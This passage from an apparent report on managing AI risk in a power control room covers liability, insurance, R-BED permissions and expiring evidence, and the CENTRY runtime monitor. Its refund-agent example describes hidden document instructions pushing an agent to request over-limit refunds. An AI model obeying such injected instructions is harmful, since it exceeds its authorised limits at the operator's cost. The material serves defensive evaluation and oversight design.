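A contract can change who pays for harm without changing how much harm occurs. Suppose it caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee, £250,000. If control-room staff approve everything the system recommends and the harm reaches £3 million, the operator and the public bear at least £2.75 million of it.

Making the supplier pay for all harm isn't a simple solution, because the supplier doesn't know how careful the operator's staff are. With the same 75% and 25% odds, it would have to add at least £975,000 a year to its price. An operator that knew its staff were careful would then pay £975,000 for protection against £300,000 of expected harm. The operator would also have less reason to keep checking.

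Reed and colleagues favour regulation that assigns responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the user still primarily responsible. A contract can follow the same principle. If the supplier promises no more than 100 unsafe recommendations a year but delivers 150, it could pay for the harm from the extra 50. If 2% of unsafe recommendations cause harm and each harmful event costs £150,000, the supplier would pay £150,000. The operator would pay for the effects of poor checking. Both sides would need access to the same logs to settle disputes.

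Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions people took. A written estimate is evidence that the operator foresaw the harm, so some managers may worry that it will be used against them. But it can also show that the operator took sensible precautions. Without an estimate, the operator would lack that defence, and a court might still decide that it should have foreseen the harm.

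Insurance protects the operator from a loss it couldn't survive. For example, the regional blackout has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and would cost £500 million. A policy that pays up to £50 million would cost the insurer an average of £50,000 a year, and the insurer would charge more to cover its expenses and reserves. But the blackout would do just as much damage, so Srivastava doesn't count insurance as a reduction in harm.

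An insurer can reduce the harm by requiring safeguards or offering discounts for them. If a safeguard halves the chance of the blackout, it prevents £250,000 of expected harm a year but saves the insurer only £25,000. The discount is therefore likely to be far smaller than the safeguard's value to the public, which makes it a poor guide for an operator deciding whether the safeguard is worth buying.

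### Permissions and evidence that expires

The operator has to decide what the assistant may do before switching it on. Srivastava sorts actions by how easily they can be undone: some have no outside effect, some can be reversed automatically by software, some take effort or compensation to reverse, and some cannot be reversed. The control room might let the assistant run calculations freely but require a person's approval before it disconnects customers, because reconnecting them later doesn't undo the outage. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a model that makes a mistake may also fail to follow its instructions.

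R-BED ties each piece of evidence to one version of the configured system. Each record has a review date and may also have an expiry date, and permission to operate can't outlast the evidence it depends on. The record also states how much the evidence depends on each component, which determines what happens after a change:

| Dependence on the changed component | Small fix | Minor update | Major change |
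|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence becomes invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slight | No effect | No effect | Review |

A major new version of the control-room model would invalidate the tests of its recommendations, but not an exercise that timed how quickly staff can take over by hand. Srivastava acknowledges that the table doesn't account for the way many small fixes can add up to a major change. He suggests that operators set their own limit on how many small fixes they accept before retesting.

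Srivastava also grades the evidence for each safeguard. The lowest grade requires only that the safeguard exists. The second requires reviewers to confirm that the model can't bypass it and that it fails safely. The third requires tests that meet a standard set in advance, and the highest requires an independent party to verify those tests. A safeguard against severe or irreversible harm must reach at least the third grade. Human review receives credit only after it has been tested with planted errors at a realistic workload.

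The person in charge then makes one of five decisions:

- **Deploy:** use the system within stated limits.
- **Restrict:** use it only under tighter conditions while evidence is incomplete.
- **Escalate:** pass the decision to someone with more authority.
- **Remediate:** fix a problem and test again before extending use.
- **Stop:** suspend or retire the system.

Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to request a refund above its limit. None of 25 forced attempts at an over-limit refund succeeds, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, using a slightly stricter formula than the rule of three. This is above the 10% limit for a pilot. The company adds a separate check on its server, and independent testers force 60 more attempts. None succeeds, which lowers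 the bound to 6%. The company may then try the agent on 5% of customer requests for 30 days. It still can't deploy the agent fully, because it has no evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never occur.

R-BED specifies how to keep records and make decisions, but it has not been validated as a way to forecast harm. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about its benefits, including that independent testers find failures that teams miss in their own systems, and reports that none has been tested. The cost of maintaining the records is also unknown. An operator could still adopt some of the rules now, such as giving each test result an expiry date.

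### Updating the estimate during operation

Periodic tests can miss a problem that develops between them. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that would update risk estimates continually. The monitor would observe only an AI system's inputs and outputs. It would predict the next interaction, measure how surprising the actual one is, infer whether the data, hardware or model is the likely source of risk, and update its predictions. Each of these three components has a risk budget, and the monitor would change the AI's configuration if one exceeded its budget.

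In an example of CENTRY's use, an AI assistant gives doctors information about medicines. It normally responds cautiously, but once it confidently states that two medicines need no special monitoring, without citing a source. CENTRY had given such a response a probability of 4%, so its surprise score is −ln 0.04 = 3.2, which is above the alarm level of 2.5. Any response with a predicted probability below about 8% would trigger the alarm. CENTRY then rates the risk from data at 0.98, above its limit of 0.3, while the risks from hardware and the model stay within their limits. It disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

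Banerjee and Raju invented these numbers, and they say that they have not yet validated CENTRY experimentally on large AI systems or benchmark data. They propose four kinds of test:

1. Check its predictions on new interactions.
2. Deliberately degrade one component, such as the data, and see whether only that component's rating rises.
3. Measure how quickly it notices changes and how often it raises false alarms.
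4. Compare the risk with and without its interventions.

The paper also contains mathematical guarantees, for example on how long CENTRY takes to detect a lasting change. These assume, among other things, that the intervention works and that the monitored risk follows a simple statistical pattern, and an operator would have to check these assumptions. The tests would also need independent records of harm, because otherwise they could show that CENTRY keeps its own ratings low without showing that anyone is safer.

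The ratings can't be used directly as estimates of expected harm. In the example, 0.98 is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, not the probability that a patient comes to harm. The monitor detects surprising answers, which may be harmless, and it may miss a mistake that the AI has made from the start. CENTRY also includes human supervision only indirectly, although a change in how carefully staff check could multiply the control room's expected harm by ten. For now, planting mistakes and counting harmful events is a simpler way to keep the estimate up to date.

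### Renewal

When the contract comes up for renewal, the operator can replace many of the original assumptions with its own records. Suppose the assistant made 130 unsafe recommendations in its first year instead of 100, and tests with planted mistakes show that 3% of unsafe recommendations now cause harm. The expected harm would then be 130 × 3% × £150,000 = £585,000.

The baseline has also changed, because it is now the expected harm if the operator stops using the assistant. If staff have lost some skill, which added £60,000 of harm a year in the earlier example, the baseline is £460,000 a year instead of £400,000. The assistant is still worse than this baseline, so the operator could demand improvements, restrict its use or invite new bids.

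The cost of leaving a supplier can keep an operator using a worse product. If switching costs £600,000 and a rival's product would cause £200,000 less harm a year at the same price, the operator needs three years of use to recover the cost of switching. The White House fact sheet tells agencies to set clear requirements that avoid this lock-in. The original contract should therefore let the operator keep its logs and test cases in a form that other suppliers' products can use, so that it can test every bidder's product on situations that have occurred in its own control room.
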